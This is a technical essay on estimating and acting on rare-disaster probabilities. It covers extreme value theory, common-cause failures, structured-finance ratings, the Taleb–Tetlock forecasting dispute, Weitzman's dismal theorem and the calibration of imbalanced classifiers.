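A normal distribution fitted to all the data mostly reflects ordinary years, which may reveal little about extreme ones. Extreme value theory offers a way to use the largest observations alone. Its central result concerns the amount by which observations exceed a high threshold. Under mild conditions, as the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the shape of the rest of the data. As Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, set it out, the chance that an excess is larger than x is approximately

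(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where the scale σ describes the typical size of an excess and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is fat, with a tail index of 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a ceiling, and the model treats anything above it as impossible.

The analyst chooses a threshold, keeps the observations above it, estimates σ and ξ from them, and uses the formula to extrapolate. The probability of a disaster in a year is then roughly the yearly number of exceedances multiplied by the chance that a given exceedance is large enough to cause a disaster.

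Suppose the water has risen above a threshold 100 times in fifty years, or twice a year, and that the scale is 20 centimeters. The site floods at 2.9 meters above the threshold, which is 14.5 times the scale. If the estimated shape is zero, the yearly probability is

2 × exp(−14.5) ≈ 1 in a million.

For an estimated shape near zero, the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, which here is 0.1. The next table shows what an error of that size does if the scale stays the same:

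| Shape ξ | Yearly probability of a flood | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 (the ceiling is 2 meters above the threshold) | $0 |
| 0 | 1 in a million | $0.1 million |
| 0.03 | 1.2 in 100,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3,900 | $26 million |

Within one standard error of the estimated shape parameter, the event's probability ranges from zero to 1 in 3,900. The decision changes at a shape parameter of about 0.03, less than a third of a standard error from the estimate, so fifty years of data can't settle it, even though the theory fits the problem well.

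Lowering the threshold would add data, but it would also include ordinary high water, which may follow a different pattern. Raising it would leave too few points, and Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20. They review more than 40 methods for choosing the threshold and note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in their choice. For daily summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016, most estimates of the shape were sensitive to the threshold. Estimates of the 100-year rainfall level were roughly constant under the standard fitting method, but rose steadily under another method as it included more data. The 139-year record is long enough to cover the 100-year level, but a 1 in a million event is far beyond it.

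The fitted ceiling can also be an artifact. Normally distributed data have no upper limit, and the theoretical shape parameter for their extremes is zero. But Belzile and Davison explain that the extremes approach this theoretical shape so slowly that a fit to real samples gives a negative value, which implies a ceiling. An analyst who took that fit literally would rule out values that can occur.

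The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest was a similar case. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) describes several models of yearly maximum temperatures, based on a related branch of the theory. One model allowed for similarities in climate between neighboring weather stations, and the 2021 maximum exceeded its estimated ceiling at 10.3% of stations. In the best model, which also allowed for extreme heat striking many stations together, the share was 3.4%. The ceilings were middle estimates from a range, so the models did not strictly rule out these temperatures, but someone relying on the middle estimates would have.

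The basic theory also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that the chances of different values do not change over time. Belzile and Davison name changing conditions and clustering, in which one storm produces several high readings, as the most common complications. They used only data from July to September for Padova because rainfall there is so seasonal. When the climate is changing or an organisation has replaced its equipment, old data may describe conditions that no longer exist, but discarding that data leaves fewer extremes to fit.

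### Failures with a common cause

An estimate of 1 in a million often comes from multiplication. Suppose a $100 billion disaster can happen only if two existing protections fail together, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million.

Records can support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of the two protections, since that takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Multiplying the two rates seems to avoid the need for three million such trials of the whole system, but it assumes that the protections fail independently, which is much harder to check.

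Suppose that 1% of each protection's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake by a maintenance crew that services both. The common cause then occurs with probability 0.00001, and each protection fails separately with probability 0.00099. The probability that both fail is

0.00001 + 0.00099² ≈ 11 in a million,

about 11 times the figure under independence. If the disaster could happen once a year in this way, the expected loss would rise from $0.1 million to $1.1 million, and a new $1 million safeguard that prevented it would become worth buying. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so more precise estimates of each protection's failure rate would hardly help.

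A third protection with the same failure rate would help only if it did not share the common cause. Three independent protections would fail together 1 time in a billion. If the 1% of failures with a common cause disabled all three, they would fail together about 1 time in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often.

A common-cause share of 1% is hard to detect. Showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 failures, none of them shared, by the rule of three. Two protections that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would need about 150,000 joint trials to produce that many failures. Inspecting what the protections have in common, such as power, software, staff and location, will usually reveal more than their failure record.

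### How small errors spread through mortgage securities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used the same reasoning to turn risky loans into securities that rating agencies considered almost risk-free. Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain the method in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) with two bonds that each pay $1 and have a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so the senior tranche loses money only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1% if defaults are independent, 2.8% if their correlation is 0.2, and 10% if the bonds always default together, in which case the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

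Real pools held many more assets, and banks often combined tranches from several pools into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and repaid half its value if it defaulted. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. They rated each tranche by comparing its simulated default risk with the historical default rates of corporate bonds. The ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to C and D, and BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating.

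Next, they changed the assumptions and rated the tranches again:

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, from the original pools | AAA | AAA | A+ | BBB− |
| Middle, from the original pools | BBB− | B+ | CCC | B+ |
| Senior, from the re-pooled tranches | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, from the re-pooled tranches | AAA | BBB− | below the scale | C |

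The middle tranche of the re-pooled securities changed the most, losing half of its expected payoff at a default probability of 10%. The middle tranches of the original pools lost 8%, and their senior tranches lost 0.01%. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the re-pooled middle tranche's expected payoff by 25%, although the average number of defaults stayed the same.

Re-pooling makes the error worse because it relies on bad luck in one pool being offset by ordinary luck in the others. An underestimated default rate affects all 40 pools at once, so combining them gives no protection against it. The ratings also depended on very small differences in default rates. Among corporate bonds, yearly rates ranged only from 0.02% for AAA to 0.75% for BBB−. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is no higher than 0.02% takes 15,000 bond-years without a default, and those years must come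 from similar bonds in a similar economy.

The agencies had little relevant history for mortgages. Yearly lending to subprime borrowers, whose credit was too weak for the standard government-backed programs, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call in March 2007 with Fitch, one of the rating agencies. Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage a year, as they had for fifty years. Asked what would happen if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, they said the model would break down completely. Falling house prices are a common cause, since they weaken borrowers across the country at the same time. Of 30 AAA tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch issued in 2007 from pools of such asset-backed securities, the agencies later downgraded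 27 to "junk", below investment grade.

Mortgage securities from the first round of pooling did much better. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013. They concluded that the agencies had misrated these securities only modestly, which challenges the usual account of the crisis. Their result is consistent with the simulation, in which the original senior tranches kept almost all of their expected payoff. Still, 2.3% is a large loss for an AAA rating. In Fitch's figures, AAA corporate bonds have a 0.19% probability of defaulting within ten years, so their average loss would be only 0.19% even if every default were a total loss. The gap does not prove that the original estimates were wrong, because mortgages tend to fail together and the housing crash was in effect one very bad draw.

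Coval and colleagues recommend treating default rates and correlations as uncertain and averaging over their possible values, which would leave far fewer securities with an AAA rating. An organisation with two protections can average over the common-cause share in the same way. If it thinks the share is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the probability that both protections fail is either 1 or 21 in a million. The average is 11 in a million, which is high enough to justify the $1 million safeguard even though the protections have an even chance of being fully independent.

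## When the size of the loss is uncertain too

The calculations so far have treated the disaster as a loss of exactly $100 billion. Suppose instead that $100 billion is the smallest loss the organisation counts as a disaster, and that the actual loss could be much larger. To decide whether the safeguard is worth buying, the organisation then needs to know both the probability of losing at least $100 billion and how large such losses tend to be.

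### Expected loss beyond a threshold

Let K be the threshold and P(x) the probability that a year's loss exceeds x. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from disasters above K into two terms:

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is what the expected loss would be if every disaster cost exactly K. The second adds the losses above K, weighting each additional dollar by the probability that the loss reaches it.

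The size of the second term depends on how fast P(x) falls. In a power-law tail it falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail index, so doubling the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α. For α above 1 the integral equals K × P(K) / (α − 1). Adding the first term and dividing by P(K) gives the mean loss once a loss has passed K:

K × α / (α − 1).

Under a power law, the mean of losses above a threshold K is 1.5K at a tail index of 3, 3K at 1.5 and 11K at 1.1. Under a normal distribution, the excess over K hardly matters. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculated that the mean of losses above a threshold is 1.36 times the threshold when the chance of exceeding it is 1 in 10, but only 1.06 times when the chance is 1 in 10,000. Under a power law with an index of 1.1, the ratio is 11 however remote the threshold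 is.

For the $1 million safeguard, assume that it prevents every loss above $100 billion, and keep the probability of such a loss at 1 in a million a year:

| Tail index | Mean loss above $100 billion | Expected loss per year | Break-even probability | Expected loss per year if $100 trillion is the most anyone can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $150 billion | $0.15 million | 6.7 in a million | $0.15 million |
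| 1.5 | $300 billion | $0.3 million | 3.3 in a million | $0.29 million |
| 1.1 | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 million | 0.9 in a million | $0.6 million |
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | none | $1.6 million |

At an index of 1.1, the break-even probability drops from 10 to about 0.9 in a million. The organisation should now buy the safeguard it would have declined, even though its estimate of the probability has not changed.

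The last column shows how fragile this result is. The formula includes losses of any size, but $100 trillion is close to the world's yearly economic output. If losses can't exceed that, the expected loss at an index of 1.1 is only $0.6 million, and the organisation should again decline the safeguard. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each would raise the maximum loss to $80 quadrillion and the expected loss to $0.84 million, still too little. The safeguard pays for itself only if losses can reach about $10²¹, ten million times the world's yearly output. A figure that large could make sense only as a value placed on future generations.

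Errors in the index matter more as the tail gets fatter. An error of 0.1 in either direction puts the mean loss between 1.48K and 1.53K if the index is 3, but between 4.3K and 11K if it is 1.2. These errors don't cancel. If the index is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the mean loss averages 7.7K, compared with 6K at 1.2. An analyst who fits a tail to 100 extreme losses and gets an index of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.12, so errors of this size are normal even with plenty of data.

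### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

The expected loss depends on much more than the probability of passing a threshold. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, two groups of researchers argued about how useful a good forecast of that probability is.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, objected to forecasts that reduced the pandemic to a single number. They drew on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which found that the death tolls of past pandemics have an extremely fat tail, with an estimated index below 1. At an index of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of past events never converges, however many are recorded. Slightly above 1, the mean is finite but almost impossible to estimate from data. By their figures, at an index of about 1.13, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable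 as one from 30 normally distributed observations.

They also called attempts to assess tails through forecasting tournaments a "masquerade". They were criticizing the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who predict political and economic events unusually well. Tetlock's forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, and their accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Missing a catastrophe can therefore add no more to the score than missing an election result.

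Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were not designed to measure tails. The US intelligence community sponsored them to improve its analysts' judgement, which required questions that would resolve soon. The organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting program's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (better) than those of its competitors, including a prediction market of analysts with classified information.

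Tetlock and colleagues wanted to separate telling real threats from false ones, which better forecasters do better, from deciding how many false alarms to accept, which is a value judgement for policymakers. In their illustrative curves, a superforecaster who catches half of the real threats raises a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, while an ordinary forecaster who catches half raises one in 31%. On this view, Tetlock's program improves the forecasts and Taleb argues for a more sensitive alarm, so the two are complementary. But in the same curves, skill helps less as the alarm becomes more sensitive. To catch 99% of threats, the superforecaster must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases and the ordinary forecaster in 96%.

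Tetlock and colleagues conceded that they had sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and perhaps not at all. Nobody, they added, had tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. The same year, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

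Tetlock and colleagues replied mainly that precaution also requires probabilities. Someone can invent a catastrophe story about genetically modified crops or a particle collider, and a society that guarded against every such story could do very little. Taleb and his co-authors had themselves written that some risk claims are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone could identify the frivolous claims without judging, at least tacitly, how likely the claimed risks are.

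In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues used the two-term formula above. Errors in the probability are limited because it can't exceed 1, but the loss has no such limit. They concluded that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about the loss. The two can even move in opposite directions, as in Taleb's example of a lognormal distribution whose mean stays fixed while its spread grows. When the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 3, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 7%, while the share of the mean that comes from outcomes above it rises from 69% to 93%. A forecaster who reported only the probability would make it seem that the danger had decreased.

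Taleb also describes how the bank Morgan Stanley decided in 2007 to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate. It took positions that would gain from a mild decline and lose heavily in a severe one. The bank was right on the yes-or-no question of whether real estate would decline, but it lost heavily because the decline was severe.

These examples show that a probability is not enough by itself, but the claim that it gives "no information" is too strong. If the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected loss is proportional to P(K), so a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the expected loss. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a president should have done if intelligence briefings in the fall of 2019 had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Unless the briefings also implied that the pandemic would be milder, any precaution with a finite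 benefit would have become ten times as valuable.

Taleb and colleagues also proved that a small error in a probability can correspond to an infinite error in the loss. This applies to someone who fixes a probability and estimates the matching loss, such as an engineer looking for the flood level with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. At an index of 1.1, a tenfold error in the probability changes the matching loss by a factor of about 8, and at an index of 3 by a factor of about 2. The mean error is infinite only if the true probability could be arbitrarily close to zero. The organisation does the reverse, fixing the loss at $100 billion and estimating the probability.

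In principle, yes-or-no forecasts can reveal the tail index, α. In a power-law tail, a loss above $1 trillion is 10^α times rarer than one above $100 billion. If forecasters put the smaller loss at 1 in a million and the larger at 1 in 12.6 million, the implied index is 1.1. If they put the larger at 1 in 32 million, it is 1.5. Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks call for whole distributions of this kind. But to distinguish an index of 1.1 from one of 1.5, forecasters would have to be right to within a factor of about 2.5 on an event rarer than 1 in 10 million, and nothing in the tournament results suggests they could be.

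Taleb's side is therefore right that success on questions in the 10% to 90% range is not evidence of skill with extreme losses. Tetlock's point about precaution is also valid, and the 2023 reply does little to answer it. If several hazards have a tail index below 1, their theoretical expected losses are all infinite, but a society with a limited budget still has to decide which to guard against first.

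### How an unknown spread can make expected loss infinite

In these examples, the losses themselves had a fat tail. A bell curve's tails also get fatter when its spread is uncertain, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this can make the expected loss infinite. He called this result the "dismal theorem" in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007) and used climate change as his main example.

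The same loss hurts poor people more than rich people. Let C be society's future consumption, with today's level equal to 1. Weitzman models this effect by assuming that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. If Y is the logarithm of C, this value equals exp(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.

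Next, suppose that Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The expected value of an extra unit is then

exp(−ημ + η²s²/2),

which is finite, because the bell curve falls faster than the exponential grows.

In practice, people must estimate s from a limited number of observations, n. Allowing for the error in that estimate replaces the bell curve with Gosset's distribution. Far from the center, the probability density of a fall of size y then shrinks in proportion to y^(−(n+1)), a power law, which is slower than the decline of a bell curve.

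The expected value of an extra unit is now found by multiplying the probability of each possible fall by the value of an extra unit after that fall, then adding up the results. As the falls get larger, the probability shrinks like a power and the value grows exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the sum stays infinite for every finite n. Expected welfare is also infinitely negative if η is above 1. Weitzman showed that the result holds for almost any distribution with an unknown scale, as long as the analyst's prior for the scale has a power-law tail.

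Weitzman agreed that a real society would not pay an infinite amount, and introduced a floor on consumption below which civilization ends. The floor depends on how much society values its survival. He put it at about 1% of today's consumption, using an η of 2 and the value people place on their own lives, about 100 times yearly consumption. If society values its survival ten times as highly, the floor falls to 0.1%. His exact theorem is that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows without limit.

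The floor matters less when there is more data. Suppose η is 2, mean growth is zero and the observations have a standard deviation of 0.2. If 0.2 were known to be the true standard deviation, an extra unit of future consumption would be worth 1.08 times as much as a unit today. With only three observations to estimate it from, the extra unit is worth about 1.8 times as much if the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and about 10 times as much if the floor is 0.1%. With ten observations, it is worth about 1.11 times as much under either floor. Without a floor, its value is infinite even with ten observations, but only because of consumption levels far below a thousandth of today's. Weitzman used n, the number of observations, as a loose measure of how much people have learned from experience, so one cannot tell from the theorem alone whether climate change is closer to the case with three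 observations or the case with ten.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, estimated the chance of extreme warming by averaging 22 studies and allowing for the extra greenhouse gas that warming releases from permafrost and other natural stores. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10 degrees Celsius at 5% and above 20 degrees at 1%, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

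### Objections to the theorem

William Nordhaus, an economist who had built leading models of climate policy, first responded in 2009. In a later version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argued that the infinity comes from the value assumed for consumption near zero. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, society should pay even if the probability of this destruction were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much, so Nordhaus proposed treating zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

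He also showed that a fat tail alone is not enough to produce the result. If the fall in consumption itself has a power-law tail, expected welfare is infinitely negative only when η is at least 1 plus the tail index. Nordhaus measured the index from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70%. Even with the lower figure, η would have to be at least about 3.4, while Weitzman's own example used 2. But these were national disasters, and the countries could still get trade and aid from outside. In a global collapse there would be no outside source of either, so the tail could be fatter.

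Nordhaus also argued that warming has a limit. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper bound of roughly 12 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered arguments of this type by pointing out that a bound on temperature, or a floor under consumption, replaces infinity with a large finite number that depends on where the analyst puts the bound. The calculation with three observations supports him, since moving the floor from 1% to 0.1% changed the answer more than fivefold. With ten observations, the same change made no visible difference.

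Other critics pointed out that Weitzman had calculated the value of one extra unit of consumption, not the total amount society should pay. Millner (2013) reviews this objection in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. If people could store consumption safely for the future, the first unit stored might be infinitely valuable. But that unit would keep future consumption above zero, so further units would have a finite value, and the best amount to store would be less than everything people have. Millner replies that no climate policy is a safe store of this kind. Cutting emissions only changes the probabilities, and if the tail is still fat enough, the expected loss can still be infinite.

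Millner finds the statistical argument less secure. Giving the scale an exponential prior, another standard way to represent ignorance about it, removes the fat tail. Physical limits on how fast the planet can warm also rule out unlimited warming by any given date. But consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature, and Millner notes that the usual models imply some consumption would remain even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. Any chance of zero consumption, however small, makes the result infinite again if η is 1 or more near zero. Millner therefore concludes that only the objection to the assumed value of consumption disposes of the theorem, and that accepting this objection means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be for society as a whole.

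Nordhaus uses building codes to illustrate how an organisation can check whether this problem affects its decision. An engineer plans for the earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then for the one that comes once in 1,000 years and so on, and checks whether the recommended distance from the fault stops changing. The organisation can likewise keep raising the assumed maximum loss and check whether its decision about the safeguard changes. At a tail index of 1.1, the expected loss is $0.31 million a year with a maximum of $1 trillion, $0.47 million with $10 trillion and $0.6 million with $100 trillion, so the organisation should decline the safeguard in all three cases. At an index of 0.8, the figures are $0.39 million, $0.86 million and $1.6 million. The choice then depends on whether a disaster could cost $100 trillion or only $10 trillion, and the organisation cannot tell which from records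 of smaller losses.

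## Getting a probability from a neural network when one class is rare

So far the organisation has used one probability for all its sites. If it has data on each site, such as sensor readings, it can train a neural network to estimate how dangerous each one is. Suppose the $100 billion disaster can happen only at a site with a certain hidden fault, that 1 site in 1,000 has the fault, and that a faulty site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. A site picked at random then has a 1 in a million chance of disaster each year, so the organisation should decline the $1 million safeguard. A site that is more than 1% likely to have the fault has a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000, so the organisation should buy the safeguard. The network is useful for this decision only if about 1% of the sites it rates as 1% likely to have the fault really have it.

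### From scores to probabilities

For each site, the network calculates a number called the logit. This is a weighted sum of the features that its earlier layers have extracted from the data, plus a constant called the intercept. The sigmoid function converts the logit z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a logit of −6.9 gives 0.001. If the score is a true probability, the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds (the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault). A network with more than two classes calculates one logit for each class, and a similar formula, softmax, turns the logits into scores that add up to 1.

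Nothing in these formulas makes the scores match real frequencies. The usual check is a reliability diagram, which Lane (2025) describes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. The analyst sorts the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of positive cases in each bin against the average score there. If the network is well calibrated, the two are about equal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the n cases,

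ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share of positive cases in b − average score in b|.

Suppose a network gives every site a score of zero. All the sites fall into the lowest bin, where the average score is 0 and the share with the fault is 0.001. The ECE is therefore only 0.001, but the network misses every faulty site. A network that gives every site 0.001 has an ECE of exactly zero and is no better at finding them. With ten bins of equal width, a network could give its lowest scores to the most dangerous sites and still have an ECE near zero, as long as every score was below 0.1 and the average score matched the share of faulty sites.

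Lane also distinguishes top-label calibration from class-wise calibration. Top-label calibration, the most common form, covers only the class with the highest score, which for almost every site is "no fault". Class-wise calibration tests each class separately, so an overestimate for one class can't cancel an underestimate for another.

### Scoring a forecast of 1 in 1,000

A scoring rule judges each forecast against what happened, without sorting forecasts into bins. The Brier score, familiar from the forecasting tournaments, averages the squared errors. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected scores are:

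| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00099900 | 0.0079 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00099998 | 0.0115 |
| 0 | 0.00100000 | infinite |

If these were yearly probabilities of the $100 billion disaster, the first two forecasts would imply expected losses of $100 million and $1 million. Their Brier scores differ by about 0.1%, and their logarithmic scores by 46%. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its error, and the square of 0.00099, the difference between the two forecasts, is about one millionth. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the forecast and the truth. With the Brier score, it also takes about 2.5 times as many test cases to distinguish the difference between the forecasts from chance.

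The logarithmic score is sensitive to bad labels, though. If the network correctly gives a site a 1 in a billion chance of a fault and an inspector mistakenly records one there, that entry adds 20.7 to the total, as much as about 2,600 sites at the average score of 0.0079.

Either score needs a baseline for comparison. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* uses π(1 − π), the Brier score of a forecast that gives everyone the prevalence π as their probability. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, this baseline is 0.000999, so a network with a Brier score of 0.001 may have learned nothing.

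### Overfitting and the rare class

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why overfitting harms a rare class more than a common one. It analyses a linear classifier, the usual form of a network's last layer. The data come from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, and the number of features is comparable to the number of training cases. With so many features, the classifier can often separate the training cases perfectly even though the clouds overlap.

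On new data, the logits of each class follow a bell curve that crosses the boundary between the classes. On the training data they follow the same curve, except that logits near or beyond the boundary are shifted to a fixed distance on the correct side, where they pile up. The theory limits the average squared shift over all training cases. Shifting the rare cases adds little to this average because there are few of them, so the best boundary ends up close to the rare class and a larger share of that class gets shifted. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, more than half of the rare class's training logits had piled up. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in features that two real networks had extracted from photographs and movie reviews. An analyst who checks calibration on the training data will therefore see two cleanly separated classes and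 miss their overlap on new data.

In their simulations, calibration got worse as the rare class became rarer, and the predicted probabilities became more inflated. They proved that the mean squared error, minus the part that depends only on prevalence, also rises with rarity, but they showed the link between rarity and calibration error only in simulations. These results are for a classifier whose boundary they had moved to give both classes the same error rate. That adjustment makes the intercept zero, as it would be for equally common classes, so part of the inflation comes from the adjustment and not from overfitting.

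A network can also be biased toward the common class. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tested TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. TabPFN was well calibrated when the classes were balanced but increasingly favored the common class as the imbalance grew.

### What a score of 0.9 means after resampling

To stop a network from neglecting the rare class, analysts often resample the training data until the classes are equal in size. Undersampling discards common cases, and random oversampling duplicates rare ones. SMOTE creates synthetic rare cases by picking a real one and one of its five nearest rare neighbours, then placing a new case at a random point on the line between them. Some analysts instead leave the data unchanged and give each rare case more weight in training.

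Bayes' theorem shows what this does to the scores. For a site with readings x,

odds of a fault = π / (1 − π) × L(x),

where π is the prevalence and L(x), the likelihood ratio, says how many times more common such readings are at faulty sites than at sound ones. Random resampling replaces π with a training prevalence π_t and leaves L(x) unchanged. Dividing the real odds by the training odds eliminates L(x):

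real odds = training odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π_t / (1 − π_t)].

With balanced classes, π_t / (1 − π_t) is 1. A score of 0.9 means training odds of 9, and at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 the real odds are 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009. The site has a 0.9% chance of the fault. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score after balanced training | Real probability of a fault | Expected loss per year |
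|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | $0.1 million |
| 0.9 | 0.89% | $0.89 million |
| 0.91 | 1.0% | $1.0 million |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | $9.0 million |
| 0.999 | 50% | $50 million |

An organisation that read 0.9 as a 90% chance would expect to lose $90 million a year at that site and would buy the safeguard, even though the correct expected loss is slightly less than the safeguard's price.

The correction adds a constant to every logit. When the training classes are balanced, the constant is the natural logarithm of π / (1 − π), where π is the real prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it is about −6.9. With more than two classes, the analyst multiplies each class's score by its real prevalence divided by its training prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

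### Tests of resampling

The derivation makes a prediction that real data can check. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients, with and without balancing the classes. They measured the calibration intercept, which is zero for a model that is right on average and negative for one that overestimates risk. After undersampling, it should be close to the constant in the correction:

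| Model and outcome | Share with the outcome | Predicted intercept | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 |
| TabPFN, raised ketones | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.31 |
| Logistic regression, coronary disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Boosted trees, low blood sugar next week | 9.6% | −2.24 | −1.02 |

The agreement is close in the first three rows but poor in the last, so the formula describes much but not all of the damage.

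For the diabetes network, balancing worsened the Brier score from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183, depending on the method. Giving everyone a probability of 13.9% would have scored 0.120, so the balanced networks gave worse probabilities than using no network. They still ranked people almost as well. The AUC, the chance that a random person with diabetes scores higher than a random person without it, fell from 0.83 to between 0.80 and 0.82.

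Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees and are not neural networks. The five public datasets had between 1.9 and 70 common cases for every rare one. The average expected calibration error rose from 0.052 without resampling to 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Cliff's delta was 0.27 for SMOTE, 0.26 for random oversampling and 0.77 for undersampling. It is the chance that a random result with resampling is higher than one without it, minus the chance that it is lower. All three methods also raised F1, a common measure of how well a model picks out the rare class, so an analyst who looked only at F1 would have thought that resampling helped.

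On the most imbalanced dataset, with 34 rare cases out of 2,417, undersampling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets of about 50 cases, because a model trained on a random sample of the same size did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of changing the share of rare cases. A model trained on balanced classes that didn't learn to tell them apart would give every case a probability of about 0.5, for an ECE of about 0.49, so the changed share alone could explain an error this large.

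Researchers who study resampling methods have mostly overlooked the problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) audited 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and its variants, and none reported a measure of calibration. Of the 69 studies that proposed a new method, 68 ranked their own as the best. The review also includes a 2019 benchmark on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, from 0.857 to 0.900. That benchmark left out strong tree ensembles. When Intharah and colleagues tested such ensembles, SMOTE made no significant difference to AUC and worsened the Brier score.

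### When the prevalence correction fails

The correction assumes that faulty and sound sites in the training data each resemble their counterparts in the real population. Random resampling satisfies this assumption, but it would fail if the organisation had trained its network on simulated faults that looked different from real ones. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which presents a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, states the same assumption when it adjusts predictions to the local rate of resistance.

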